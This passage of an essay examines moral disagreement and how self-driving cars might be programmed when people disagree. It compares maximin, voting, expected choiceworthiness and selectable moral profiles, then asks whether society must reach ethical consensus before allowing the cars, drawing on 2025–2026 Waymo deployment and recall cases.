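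Self-interest can also make people resist moral views that would require them to change their behaviour. This probably matters for self-driving cars, since the surveys found that people who judge a crash from the passenger's position tend to protect the passenger. The philosopher David Brink adds that many people have not thought systematically about their moral views. If so, some disagreements might disappear once people tried to make their judgements about different cases fit together.

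How much disagreement would remain after all this is an empirical question, and researchers have found some candidates for radical disagreement. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest and found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he did not think different factual beliefs could explain. More recently, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have drawn on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied a "culture of honor" among white people in the American South that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Cohen and Nisbett traced this culture to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter cattle thieves.

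Doris and colleagues tentatively conclude that this difference might well survive under ideal conditions. An optimist can reply that neither Northerners nor Southerners have reflected systematically on when violence is justified. But philosophers disagree about which influences count as distortions. Many treat emotion as a source of bias, for example, while others think it helps people notice what matters morally. Until they settle this, nobody can say with much confidence how much moral disagreement is radical.

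Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that convergence is part of what it means for something to be right. Roughly, Smith holds that people have a reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, with all the relevant information and coherent desires. On this theory, moral facts exist only if all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. Smith is fairly hopeful that they would, partly because people now agree on some questions they once debated fiercely, such as slavery.

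Even if Smith is right, actual people may still disagree, since none of them is fully rational. A car's designers face a related problem if they try to work out what people would accept under ideal conditions. Robinson points out that such hypothetical agreement is easy to find, because theorists can leave out whatever causes the disagreement. But people can then argue about which idealisation is correct. They might disagree about whether passengers behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose a car that minimises harm, or whether that choice matters if most real people want a car that favours its passengers.

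Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the main moral theories are closer than they seem. After revising them, he concluded that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles. (A rule consequentialist judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.) He compared the theories' supporters to climbers going up different sides of the same mountain.

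If Parfit is right, much philosophical disagreement could disappear without anyone abandoning their tradition. But his conclusion does not cover act consequentialists, who assess each act by its own results, and it depends on revisions that many Kantians and contractualists reject. Susan Wolf, whose reply appears in the book, doubted that the traditions had to lead to a single principle. The survey evidence is not encouraging either, since in 2020 philosophers were still spread almost evenly across three families of theories.

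Parfit had earlier suggested that it was too soon to give up on convergence, because people have practised secular moral reasoning for only a short time. Religion may have held back moral inquiry, much as it held back science before the scientific revolution. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that ethics can never make progress, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to allow driverless taxis next year.

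Past moral change is better evidence for convergence than any theory of ideal conditions, because it involved real people. The near-universal condemnation of slavery shows that a society can reach consensus on a question that once seemed impossible to settle. However, it doesn't show that argument alone produced the change. A sceptic like Mackie could say that ways of life changed first and moral opinions followed. The explanation may not matter much for predicting whether people will agree about self-driving cars. As more people ride in the cars and walk past them every day, their views could become more alike through argument or through changes in how they live.

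People who disagree about self-driving cars could also move further apart. Arvan, in *The Dark Side of Morality*, suggests that people become polarised partly because they think individuals can discover moral truth on their own, through intuition or argument. According to one theory of polarisation, group members adopt slightly more extreme views to impress one another, which gradually makes the whole group more extreme. According to another, like-minded people keep giving each other new arguments for their own side. A cyclists' group and a motorists' group might each spend years discussing self-driving cars among themselves and end up further apart.

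Arvan hypothesizes that people might do better if they treated moral truths as something they create by negotiating compromises, but leaves this for researchers to test. Many people would find this view of moral truth hard to accept, because someone who believes that steering at a bystander is murder will not think that a negotiation could make it right. But people can negotiate a rule for cars without believing that the negotiation creates moral truth.

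### A crash dilemma and a left turn

The pessimist's argument works well for the car that can avoid a group of pedestrians only by killing one person on the pavement. The example fixes the facts, and the passengers are safe either way, so neither ignorance nor a passenger's self-interest can explain why people disagree. Some will want the car to save the larger number, while others will think the person on the pavement has a right not to become a target, whatever the numbers.

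It is hard to see what neutral method could settle this disagreement. Somebody behind a veil of ignorance might want the car to turn, because a randomly chosen person is more likely to be in the larger group. But people who believe in the bystander's right need not accept that their odds of survival are what matters. The two sides also cannot easily compromise, since the car either turns or it doesn't, and both would think a car that turned at random half the time was doing the wrong thing half the time.

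The optimist can make some progress by asking for a general rule instead of a verdict on one case. People might feel less safe on the pavement if they knew that cars might drive onto it to save a larger group, and software that allowed this might sometimes do it by mistake. Along with Davnall's point about the risks of swerving, these effects give someone who cares only about outcomes reason to accept the rule that cars should brake and stay off the pavement. That person and the defender of the bystander's right would still disagree about the original example, in which none of these effects occurs.

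Factual evidence can do much more to resolve disagreement about the left turn. Suppose, as before, that one turn in ten million injures somebody, and that the detour takes two minutes and is perfectly safe. Preventing one injury then takes about 333,000 hours of passengers' time, or 38 years. Now suppose that at a badly designed junction one turn in ten thousand injures somebody. Preventing one injury there would take 333 hours, or two weeks, divided among ten thousand passengers. Most people would probably send the cars round the block at the second junction, including many who would let them turn at the first.

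Moral theory still matters in between. A utilitarian will add up all the delays and compare the total with the injury. A contractualist may refuse to add them up, because no passenger loses more than two minutes, which is trivial compared with the injury. Another contractualist may compare the two minutes with the one-in-ten-million risk that each person faced beforehand, and find the turn easy to justify. These disagreements could last for centuries. But all three could accept a rule that cars should avoid left turns at junctions where the risk exceeds some threshold, and then argue about the threshold. A strict opponent of adding up small delays would want it very low, but could still compromise on a number between theirs and the utilitarian's.

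Philosophers' answers to other questions partly fit this picture. No moral theory attracted more than 37% of them in the PhilPapers survey, but 75% thought capital punishment impermissible and 82% thought abortion permissible in the first trimester. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the survey offered three theories but only two answers to each of these practical questions. Philosophers may also agree on practical questions because they have similar politics. Some practical questions still divide them sharply. About 48% thought it permissible to eat meat, while 27% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism.

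Concrete questions can still be hard to agree on. Eating meat may be so divisive because many vegetarians think it wrongs the animal, and don't see it as a matter of balancing costs and benefits. Similarly, people who think a car must never steer at a bystander would not be satisfied if it did so less often. Most everyday driving rules are more like the left turn, where people can accept that a car will impose some risk and argue about how much.

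## Can a car be programmed for people who disagree?

Engineers cannot leave the disputed parts of a car's software undecided. At every junction the car will either turn or go round the block, and in a crash dilemma even a car without special instructions will hit somebody. Engineers therefore need a way to proceed while people still disagree.

Robinson divides the possible methods into three kinds. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution combines people's actual views fairly, much as Carla and Dan might split their holiday between skiing and snorkelling. An epistemic solution treats people's views as evidence about what is morally true, just as Alice's and Bob's conflicting beliefs are evidence about whether the cinema is open. Disputes about taste usually call for a compromise solution, and disputes about fact usually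 call for an epistemic one. Robinson argues that it isn't obvious which kind of solution to use for moral disputes.

We can try the methods on a single case. A car will kill two people in the road if it stays on course, or one bystander on the pavement if it swerves. Its passengers are safe either way. Suppose 60% of the public think the car should minimise deaths, and 40% think it must never steer at a bystander.

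### A rule from behind the veil of ignorance

The crudest moral solution is for the programmers to program the car with whichever moral theory they believe. Robinson finds it hard to name anyone who recommends this, since the programmers might be wrong. A more promising idea is to find a rule that everyone would accept under fair conditions, even if they don't all accept it now.

The philosopher Derek Leben took this approach in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would follow a rule called maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Leben applies this rule to chances of survival. The car estimates each affected person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares their next-lowest chances, and if they are still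 tied, it picks one at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a car with one passenger when four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of it. If the car slows down but stays on course, each pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival and the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, each pedestrian has a 99% chance and the passenger has a 1% chance. The algorithm compares the lowest chance of survival under each option and picks the option where it is higher, so the car slows down and hits the pedestrians. On average, 1.19 of the five people survive, compared with 3.97 if the car swerves. If the 5% and 1% were swapped, the car would swerve into the wall.

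Leben replies that any rule will seem wrong in some cases if a car follows it consistently, and that people who really didn't know which of the five they would be might prefer maximin. The second reply is doubtful. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 24% chance of survival if the car slowed down and a 79% chance if it swerved. A self-interested person would need a good reason to choose 24%. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that people would use maximin, which Rawls's critics dispute.

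Maximin also gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. If one manoeuvre gives one person a 1% chance of survival and a hundred others a 99% chance, while another gives all 101 people a 1.1% chance, maximin selects the second. On average, about one person would then survive instead of 99.

In the case with two people and a bystander, the lowest chance of survival is zero whichever way the car goes. Whether the number of victims then matters depends on how the programmers interpret "setting aside". If the car removes one zero from each list, the list for staying on course still has a zero and the list for swerving doesn't, so the car swerves. If it removes all the zeros, everyone left on either list is sure to survive, so the car chooses at random.

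Keeling objects that algorithms like Leben's require too much information. A car may be unable to detect how many people are in the van ahead, let alone estimate each person's chance of survival. This is a serious problem for a rule whose output can change because of a difference of four percentage points. Keeling thinks philosophers should explain which features of a collision matter morally and then work with engineers and others on the design, rather than try to write the car's instructions themselves.

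Another worry is that the rule rewards people for being fragile. In the example, the car spares the passenger because hitting the wall is slightly deadlier than being hit by the car, so a passenger who made the car safer could lose that protection. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that this incentive is weak, because such dilemmas are rare and safety precautions are useful all the time.

### Letting people vote

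Leben argues in *Ethics for Robots* that engineers should work on the problem of how self-interested people can cooperate, and should not simply imitate human moral psychology. Many computer scientists have done something closer to the opposite, and asked people what they want. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a compromise solution that uses answers from the Moral Machine. It has four steps:

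1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The team had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. A program learns each voter's preferences. It gives a weight to features such as the number of victims and their ages, and uses these weights to score any outcome, including ones the voter never saw.
3. The program combines the individual models into one, by averaging the weights.
4. In a real dilemma, the car uses the combined model to predict how people would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule.

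The car would reach the fourth step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine what to do.

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters for their system. In their model, each outcome has a typical score, and individual scores vary randomly around it, with the same spread for every outcome. The outcome with the highest typical score wins, or at least ties for first place, under all the common voting rules.

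The proof is correct, but the theorem applies only after the system has dealt with most of the disagreement. The third step averages individual people's weights into one set that represents the whole population. Anyone who objects to the result will want to know why the designers averaged them.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging people's preferences affects minorities. They imagined a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and calculated how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. Even if everyone is honest, the smaller group's share of these decisions is less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move further apart. According to their formulas, a 40% minority gets its way in about 37% of disputed cases if the groups agree on half of all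 cases, but in only about a quarter of disputed cases if they agree on one case in six.

People might also exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards themselves. If one group does this, the other can too, and Feffer and colleagues showed that the majority can always cancel out whatever the minority reports. Sometimes the process never settles, because each group keeps wanting to change its answer, but whenever it does settle, the majority wins every dispute.

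This result assumes that people know how large the groups are and which way the average is leaning. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not know this and had little reason to lie. If a government announced that it would use the next survey to program every car in the country, motoring and cycling organisations would have a reason to coach their members on how to answer.

Other ways of combining views have their own drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight discourages individuals from lying, but in this two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's preferences for every car gives nobody a reason to lie and gives a 40% minority a 40% chance of getting its way, but it lets one person decide for everyone. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone could reconcile conflicting values, and suggest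 that people may also need ways to discuss them.

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes John Harris's objection that a society should decide matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Keeling adds that public acceptance may be necessary for a good rule but isn't sufficient. If the public voted for an immoral principle, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. The Moral Machine's users did favour executives over homeless people, at least when they couldn't state a policy directly.

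Another kind of compromise combines principles instead of votes. Designers give the car several goals, and it looks for a path that does reasonably well on all of them. Researchers in Munich developed a path planner that works somewhat like this, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. According to IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*, it draws on five principles, including reducing risk and giving priority to whoever would be worst affected. Franziska Poszler, one of the researchers, says in a release on Presseportal that relying only on traditional ethical theories had led to "a dead end", because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. A planner that compares thousands of paths can often find one that violates each principle only slightly. But when a path lowers the total risk and raises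 it for the person worst affected, whether the planner chooses it depends on how much weight each principle gets.

### Acting on more than one theory

Supporters of epistemic solutions think that if careful people disagree about morality, a car's designers should not treat any one theory as certain. Among those whom Robinson mentions are Bogosian, who wants machines to be "fundamentally uncertain about morality", and Bhargava and Kim, who wrote about self-driving cars in particular. The most popular method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how good or bad the option is according to that theory. The designers assign each theory a probability, or credence, and the car chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by credence:

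EC(option) = p₁ × C₁(option) + p₂ × C₂(option) + … + pₙ × Cₙ(option)

Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory and C₁ is that theory's score for the option.

In the case of the two people and the bystander, suppose that only the number of deaths matters under Theory A. Under Theory B, staying on course is permissible but steering at the bystander is wrong. The designers might give Theory A a credence of 0.6 because 60% of people accept it. They could also give extra weight to the views of people who have thought harder about the question. Robinson notes that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a popular vote may be a poor guide.

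| | Credence | Stay on course (two die) | Swerve (one bystander dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.6 | −2 | −1 |
| Theory B | 0.4 | 0 | −4 |
| Weighted average | | −1.2 | −2.2 |

The car stays on course even though Theory A, which favours swerving, is more likely than not to be right. Staying is a fairly small mistake if Theory A is true, but swerving is a large one if Theory B is true. With these scores, the car would swerve only if the credence in Theory A were above 0.8. A majority vote favours swerving by 60% to 40% because it does not count how much is at stake for each theory.

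The outcomes of a real car's choices are also uncertain. Keeling describes the usual way to handle this, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose staying on course would certainly kill the two people, but swerving has only a 50% chance of killing the bystander. Halving the score for swerving under both theories improves its weighted average from −2.2 to −1.1, so the car swerves after all. Some defenders of Theory B would refuse to halve the score, because they think steering at somebody is wrong even if the car might miss.

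The −4 is hard to justify. On Theory B, swerving is worse than staying, but the theory doesn't imply that swerving is four times as bad as one death is on Theory A. If the designers divide all of Theory B's scores by four, the scores become 0 and −1, and staying is still better on that theory. But the weighted average for swerving is now −1.0, which is better than the −1.2 for staying, so the car swerves. It does so whenever Theory B's score for swerving is above −1.5. The car's decision can therefore depend on the scale the designers use to compare the theories, even if the theories and the credences stay the same.

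One remedy is to adjust the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size for every theory. When there are only two options, this turns the method into a majority vote weighted by credence, and the car swerves. The designers could instead equalise the theories' scores over the whole set of decisions a car might face, so that this decision could still have higher stakes under Theory B than under Theory A. But then the answer would depend on which decisions they included. And if Theory B absolutely forbids steering at a bystander, its supporters may want to give that option a score of minus infinity. Any credence in Theory B above zero would then rule out swerving, even to save a thousand people.

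Averaging voters' scores involves the same sum. If 60% of voters think swerving is better by 1 point and 40% think it is worse by 4, the average voter thinks it is worse by 1 point, and the car stays on course. One designer would call this a compromise between people, and another would call it a bet on which theory is true. Both would face the same problem, since comparing the strength of two people's moral views is no easier than putting two theories on one scale.

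### Different settings for different cars

All these methods give every car the same answer. Alternatively, the software could allow several moral positions and let someone else choose between them. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) developed such a system, called Ethical Valence Theory, which combines three elements.

Everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much the public wants the car to protect people of that kind. The car has a moral profile, a rule for weighing its passengers against everyone else. A car with the "risk-averse altruist" profile protects the person with the highest valence unless that would put the passengers at severe risk. A car with the "threshold egoist" profile protects its passengers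 unless that would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

Evans and colleagues simulated a car that must hit another car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's passengers the lowest. At 54 km/h, hitting the wall or the other car would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruist profile hits the pedestrian. The egoist profile hits the wall, because hitting the pedestrian would severely injure someone who ranks above the passengers. At 27 km/h, neither the wall nor the pedestrian collision counts as severe, and the choices reverse, with the altruist profile hitting the wall and the egoist profile hitting the pedestrian. Someone who chose the altruist profile for its name might be surprised that it hits the pedestrian at 54 km/h.

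The valences are controversial too. In the example, young pedestrians rank first, although Germany's ethics commission rejects distinctions based on age and most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore it. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that a stricter version could rank people only by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian. Taking helmets into account can also cause trouble. If the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, hitting the one with a helmet does less harm but punishes people for wearing helmets.

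Ethical Valence Theory's designers wanted it to accommodate different moral positions. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, a related paper by de Moura, Chatila and Evans, illustrates one decision algorithm with three different policies. The theory does not determine which profile is right, so someone still has to pick one.

In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor suggested letting the passenger decide, using an "ethical knob" that could be set anywhere from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic. This would respect the passenger's conscience and make it clearer who is responsible for the choice. But people outside the car would have no say in the setting. In the case of the two people and the bystander, the passenger is in no danger, so the passenger's moral views would only determine which strangers die. It is also unclear who would set the knob in a driverless taxi. If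 each rider did, the bystander's safety would depend on the most recent rider's choice.

Gogoll and Müller, also writing in 2017, argued for a single mandatory setting. They thought personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma like the one Bonnefon and colleagues found among car buyers. To use invented figures, suppose each person's yearly risk of dying on the road is 10 in a million if all cars minimise deaths, and 13 in a million if all cars protect their own passengers. Someone who switches to the protective setting while everyone else's car minimises deaths lowers their risk to 8. Someone who keeps the death-minimising setting while everyone else's car is protective has a risk of 15. Each person is safer with the protective setting whatever the others do, but if everyone chooses it, they all face a risk of 13 instead of 10.

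This is a good argument against letting people choose settings out of self-interest, but a weaker one against letting them choose for moral reasons. Someone who wants their car never to steer at a bystander isn't trying to gain an advantage over other drivers, and may accept a slightly higher risk of dying to avoid using people in this way. A mandatory setting would stop people from acting on that view without showing that it's mistaken.

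### Disagreement about the method

These methods can give different answers in the case of the two people and the bystander. Under a majority vote, the car should swerve. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would keep it on course, or make it swerve if the designers used a different scale. Leben's algorithm might choose at random, and an ethical knob would leave the decision to the passenger. People who disagree about the case can often see which method favours their side, so they have a reason to disagree about the method as well.

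Robinson shows how this can go on indefinitely. Some people think a law requiring seat belts is morally necessary because it saves lives, while others find it repugnant because it limits freedom. A decision-making system could treat the answer as uncertain but treat a vote as certainly the right way to decide. If people then disagree about whether to vote, the system could assign credences to the different methods and choose the one with the highest expected score. That method might be a vote, which might produce a compromise such as a small fine for not wearing a seat belt. But somebody could object to the credences, and the designers would need another method to deal with that objection. At some point they have to use a method that not everyone has accepted.

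Robinson proposes that they choose the starting point by moral risk, meaning how likely a choice is to be morally wrong and how much would be lost if it were. An option that every plausible theory permits carries little moral risk, even if it isn't the best option under any of them. Methods carry moral risk too. A vote based on poor information may be riskier than an expert judgement based on good information, and the reverse can also be true. For example, a system that learned about gender from the Moral Machine's forced choices would be riskier than one that learned from surveys in which people could choose equal treatment.

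Robinson is not sure that epistemic solutions are the safest, even though they are meant to guard against choosing the wrong theory. Alice and Bob can agree on what would show that the cinema is open, but people often disagree about what counts as evidence for a moral claim. A car that relied on such evidence might make worse mistakes than one that relied on a vote.

Robinson accepts that moral risk does not clearly favour any of the three kinds of solution. Calculating moral risk also brings back the problem of scale. With the original scores, staying on course has a 0.6 probability of a loss of 1, and swerving has a 0.4 probability of a loss of 4, so the expected losses are 0.6 and 1.6. Staying is therefore less risky, but only if the score of −4 is right. A supporter of Theory A who thinks a loss of 4 is far too large will disagree about the moral risk too. The proposal is more useful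 for ruling out bad methods than for choosing between good ones.

The choice of method doesn't matter when all the theories agree. At the badly designed junction where one turn in ten thousand injures somebody, a utilitarian and most contractualists would presumably send the cars round the block. If every theory in the calculation ranks the detour first, it will win under any set of credences, on any scale, and in a vote. Designers can therefore look first for options that win under every method, which they are much more likely to find in ordinary driving than in crash dilemmas. For the remaining decisions, somebody has to choose a method, and people on the losing side may reasonably ask what gives that person the right to choose.

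## Must a society agree on the ethics before it allows the cars?

One answer is that nobody has the right to deploy self-driving cars until society agrees on the ethics, so the government should keep them off public roads until then. People who hold this view might worry that the public may refuse to use cars that follow moral rules it rejects. They might worry that a mistaken rule does far more harm when a whole fleet follows it than when one driver does. Or they might think it illegitimate to make people bear risks under moral rules they had no part in making.

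### Will people refuse to ride?

In a well-known version of the acceptance argument, Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, argued that consumers would switch to self-driving cars only if they understood where the software's ethical principles came from. They wrote that even if ethicists agreed on how to resolve crash dilemmas, their work would be "useless" if the public rejected the answer and opted out.

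In *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, Lundgren (2020) doubts this prediction about behaviour. People buy many products from companies whose policies they dislike. In a 2014 survey that Lundgren also cites, 44% of respondents said the passenger should decide whether a car kills its passenger or a child, and 33% said lawmakers should. But someone who wants to choose the setting may still buy a car that doesn't offer the choice.

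Waymo's passenger numbers also count against the prediction. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Society had still not agreed about crash dilemmas by then. But California has about 39 million people, so Waymo provides less than one ride a week for every hundred residents. Enough people accept the cars to support a growing service, but the ride numbers are little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

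Surveys of trust are not much help, because someone who distrusts the cars might still ride in one. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) also found that reported trust and acceptance fluctuate significantly, and the review predates most of Waymo's expansion.

Passengers may not know what their car would do in a crash dilemma. *How Driverless Cars Think*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for public debate about what developers should have to disclose about the values in their cars, which suggests that developers were disclosing little. Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet sizes, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026). So the acceptance argument has not been fully tested. Some passengers might stop riding after a well-publicised crash in which a car seemed to choose its victim.

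People can also opt out politically by opposing the cars' expansion. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) gives several examples, from the point of view of a climate campaigner who wants better public transport instead. The board of San Diego's transit agency voted to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight, and an organisation of taxi workers warned that the cars threaten drivers' livelihoods. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who used to champion Waymo, demanded "Prove it before you deploy it" and warned the state that stalled cars could block ambulances and fire engines in an emergency.

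The worry about livelihoods has some support. The data company Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (reported in Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). The timing alone cannot show that Waymo caused the fall.

These opponents object to lost jobs, blocked streets and a lack of local control. An agreement about whom a car should hit when it must hit somebody would not satisfy them, because it would not address these complaints.

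### One rule in every car

The scale argument starts from a real difference between drivers and software. If ten thousand drivers misjudge how much room to leave a cyclist, some will leave too little and others too much, but ten thousand cars running the same software will all make the same mistake. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas*, agree that this makes the software a matter for public policy, in emergencies as well as in ordinary driving. They add that lawmakers have the same reason to regulate a human driving habit if enough drivers share it.

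Waymo has already had faults of this kind. According to Hatlestad, the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In May 2026, it took its cars off freeways nationwide because they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. After an attempted fix, three cars drove into another closure, and in November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from every freeway in the state.

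But nobody disagreed about the ethics of these cases. A utilitarian and a Kantian would both tell the car to stop for the school bus. Agreeing on moral principles beforehand would not have prevented the faults, but better testing might have, and regulators could limit the damage by withdrawing the cars. Agreement would not prevent moral mistakes either. A society could agree on a bad rule and copy it into every car, and wider agreement would leave fewer people looking for the mistake.

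The scale argument is therefore a better reason to proceed cautiously than to wait for consensus. A government can begin with a few cars in a small area and require companies to report problems. A single software update can also correct the whole fleet, although the first correction may fail, as it did in the construction zones.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues propose that each political community treat all the self-driving cars in its territory as a single fleet under common rules, rather than let every company write its own "code of ethics". This would give the public more control over the rules, but any mistaken rule would apply to every company's cars.

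### Waiting for ethicists to agree

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, propose a stricter condition than most. They think machines should follow explicit principles supported by a consensus of ethicists, and should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They are hopeful about reaching consensus, because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. According to the website Machine Ethics, researchers find cases on which there is general agreement, identify the features that matter, derive a principle that balances conflicting duties, and only then deploy the machine.

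GenEth is a program that helps ethicists with the middle steps. One of its test cases is assisted driving, where a human drives and the car has to decide whether to take over. The ethicists score each option on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

Suppose somebody is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. Taking over scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for preventing harm, while leaving the driver in control scores +1 and −1. The difference is −2 for autonomy and +2 for preventing harm. The ethicists judge that the car should take over in this case, but not if the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. From six cases like these, the program derived a principle that fits all six and can be applied to new cases.

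Anderson and Anderson then put 28 questions from four fields, including driving, to five ethicists. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on every question a majority of the ethicists agreed with it. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four matched it on 95 of their 112 answers (85%). The program had also learned from about 60% of the test cases, including six of the eight about driving.

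Ethicists agree about when a car should overrule a careless driver, which is encouraging. But those cars can leave the disputed decisions to the driver. A self-driving car has no driver to leave them to, so ethicists would have to agree on which option in a crash dilemma counts as not choosing. Taken literally, the proposal would keep self-driving cars off any road where a disputed case might arise, which is probably every road. Human drivers would still face the same cases, with no more agreement about what they should do. If self-driving cars turned out to be safer, waiting would lead to more deaths.

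### Politics and safety

Himmelreich thinks the demand for moral agreement confuses whether a rule is morally right with whether a company has the authority to impose it. Even if everybody agreed that eating meat is wrong, they might still deny that a private company has the authority to regulate it. Similarly, even if everybody agreed that cars should avoid a certain left turn, that would not entitle Waymo to impose this on the whole city. So moral agreement is not enough to make a rule legitimate, and it may not be necessary either. Himmelreich wants companies to democratise decisions that affect people's liberty, safety or opportunities, for example through government regulation or public deliberation.

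Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues separate politics from morality more sharply. They say a moral question is about what "I" should do, given other people's interests, while a political question is about what "we" should do, given our ends and the means available. A lawmaker who regulates self-driving cars should therefore ask which rules best serve the community's ends. The lawmaker should take citizens' moral opinions into account as facts, but those opinions do not determine the answer. Even if philosophers discovered the correct moral theory, other experts would reject it, and lawmakers would still have to handle the disagreement.

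Suppose a community wants its traffic policy to save as many lives as possible. Its parliament might require cars to prioritise pedestrians' safety in most circumstances, because pedestrians are more vulnerable. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say this favours no particular group, since everybody can be both a pedestrian and a passenger. Parliament could adopt the rule without choosing between Kantian ethics and utilitarianism.

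But people also disagree about the community's ends. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that a community might rank individual freedom well above safety, and they treat discovering its ranking as a mainly empirical task, which they leave to others. People who rarely ride in the cars, however, may rank safety and speed differently from regular passengers. Before lawmakers can serve "our" ends, they have to decide how much weight to give each group's ends, which looks a lot like the original moral question.

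Lundgren would rather deal with safety before crash dilemmas. Crash dilemmas are rare, so good safety requirements will probably save more people than good crash rules. And if self-driving cars are too dangerous to allow, it hardly matters how they would behave in a crash dilemma. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't remove the need for moral judgement, because people can disagree about what "safe" means. Roundabouts have more accidents than four-way crossings, but the accidents are mostly minor, so which is safer depends on whether the aim is to reduce accidents or to reduce deaths and serious injuries.

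Lundgren prefers the roundabout, in line with Vision Zero, a traffic policy that aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries. A government that postpones the debate about crash dilemmas still has to choose between these measures before it can judge whether a car is safe enough.

### Agreeing for different reasons

People may be able to make such choices together without sharing a moral theory. Rawls hoped that people with different but reasonable religions and philosophies could reach an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. For example, they could all accept that a car may not put a pedestrian in serious danger to save its passengers a few seconds. A utilitarian can accept this because the danger outweighs the time saved, a Kantian because endangering the pedestrian would treat their safety as a mere means to the passengers'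 convenience, and a religious citizen because they believe life is sacred.

All three believe the principle is right, so they have a reason to keep it when the political situation changes. A truce is less stable. If motorists accepted the principle only because they could not outvote pedestrians, they would drop it as soon as they had the votes.

Brändle and Schmidt apply this idea to self-driving cars. They argue that because the cars put people's lives at risk, the rules for them must be justified by public reason, which starts from beliefs all reasonable citizens share. Researchers would first look for these beliefs in philosophical arguments, existing law and surveys such as the Moral Machine. Citizens would then have to adjust the beliefs until they fit together. For instance, most people believe that there is a right to travel and that nobody may impose serious health risks on others,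 so they need to work out how far each belief should give way to the other.

The government's options then depend on how much citizens agree on. If citizens share many beliefs, they might be able to justify a detailed rule, such as one requiring a car in a crash dilemma to keep going in its original direction unless turning would significantly reduce the risk to the person worst affected. If they share only a few vague beliefs, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap. They find this unsatisfying because traffic law relies on ideas such as "anticipatory driving" that are hard to turn into software, and because a computer could follow better rules than a human can. But the stopgap means that even on their fairly demanding view, a society could allow the cars without settling what the cars should do in crash dilemmas.

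Brändle and Schmidt think disagreement could sometimes justify a ban. If people could not agree on what counts as a responsible human driver, the government would have no standard for licensing the cars. They also imagine a country where every car follows utilitarian rules. A Kantian there might be unable to use the cars in good conscience, and would gradually lose access to transport as other vehicles disappeared. This is a good objection to programming one disputed theory into every car, but a weaker one against the stopgap, since most Kantians already live with the rules for human drivers.

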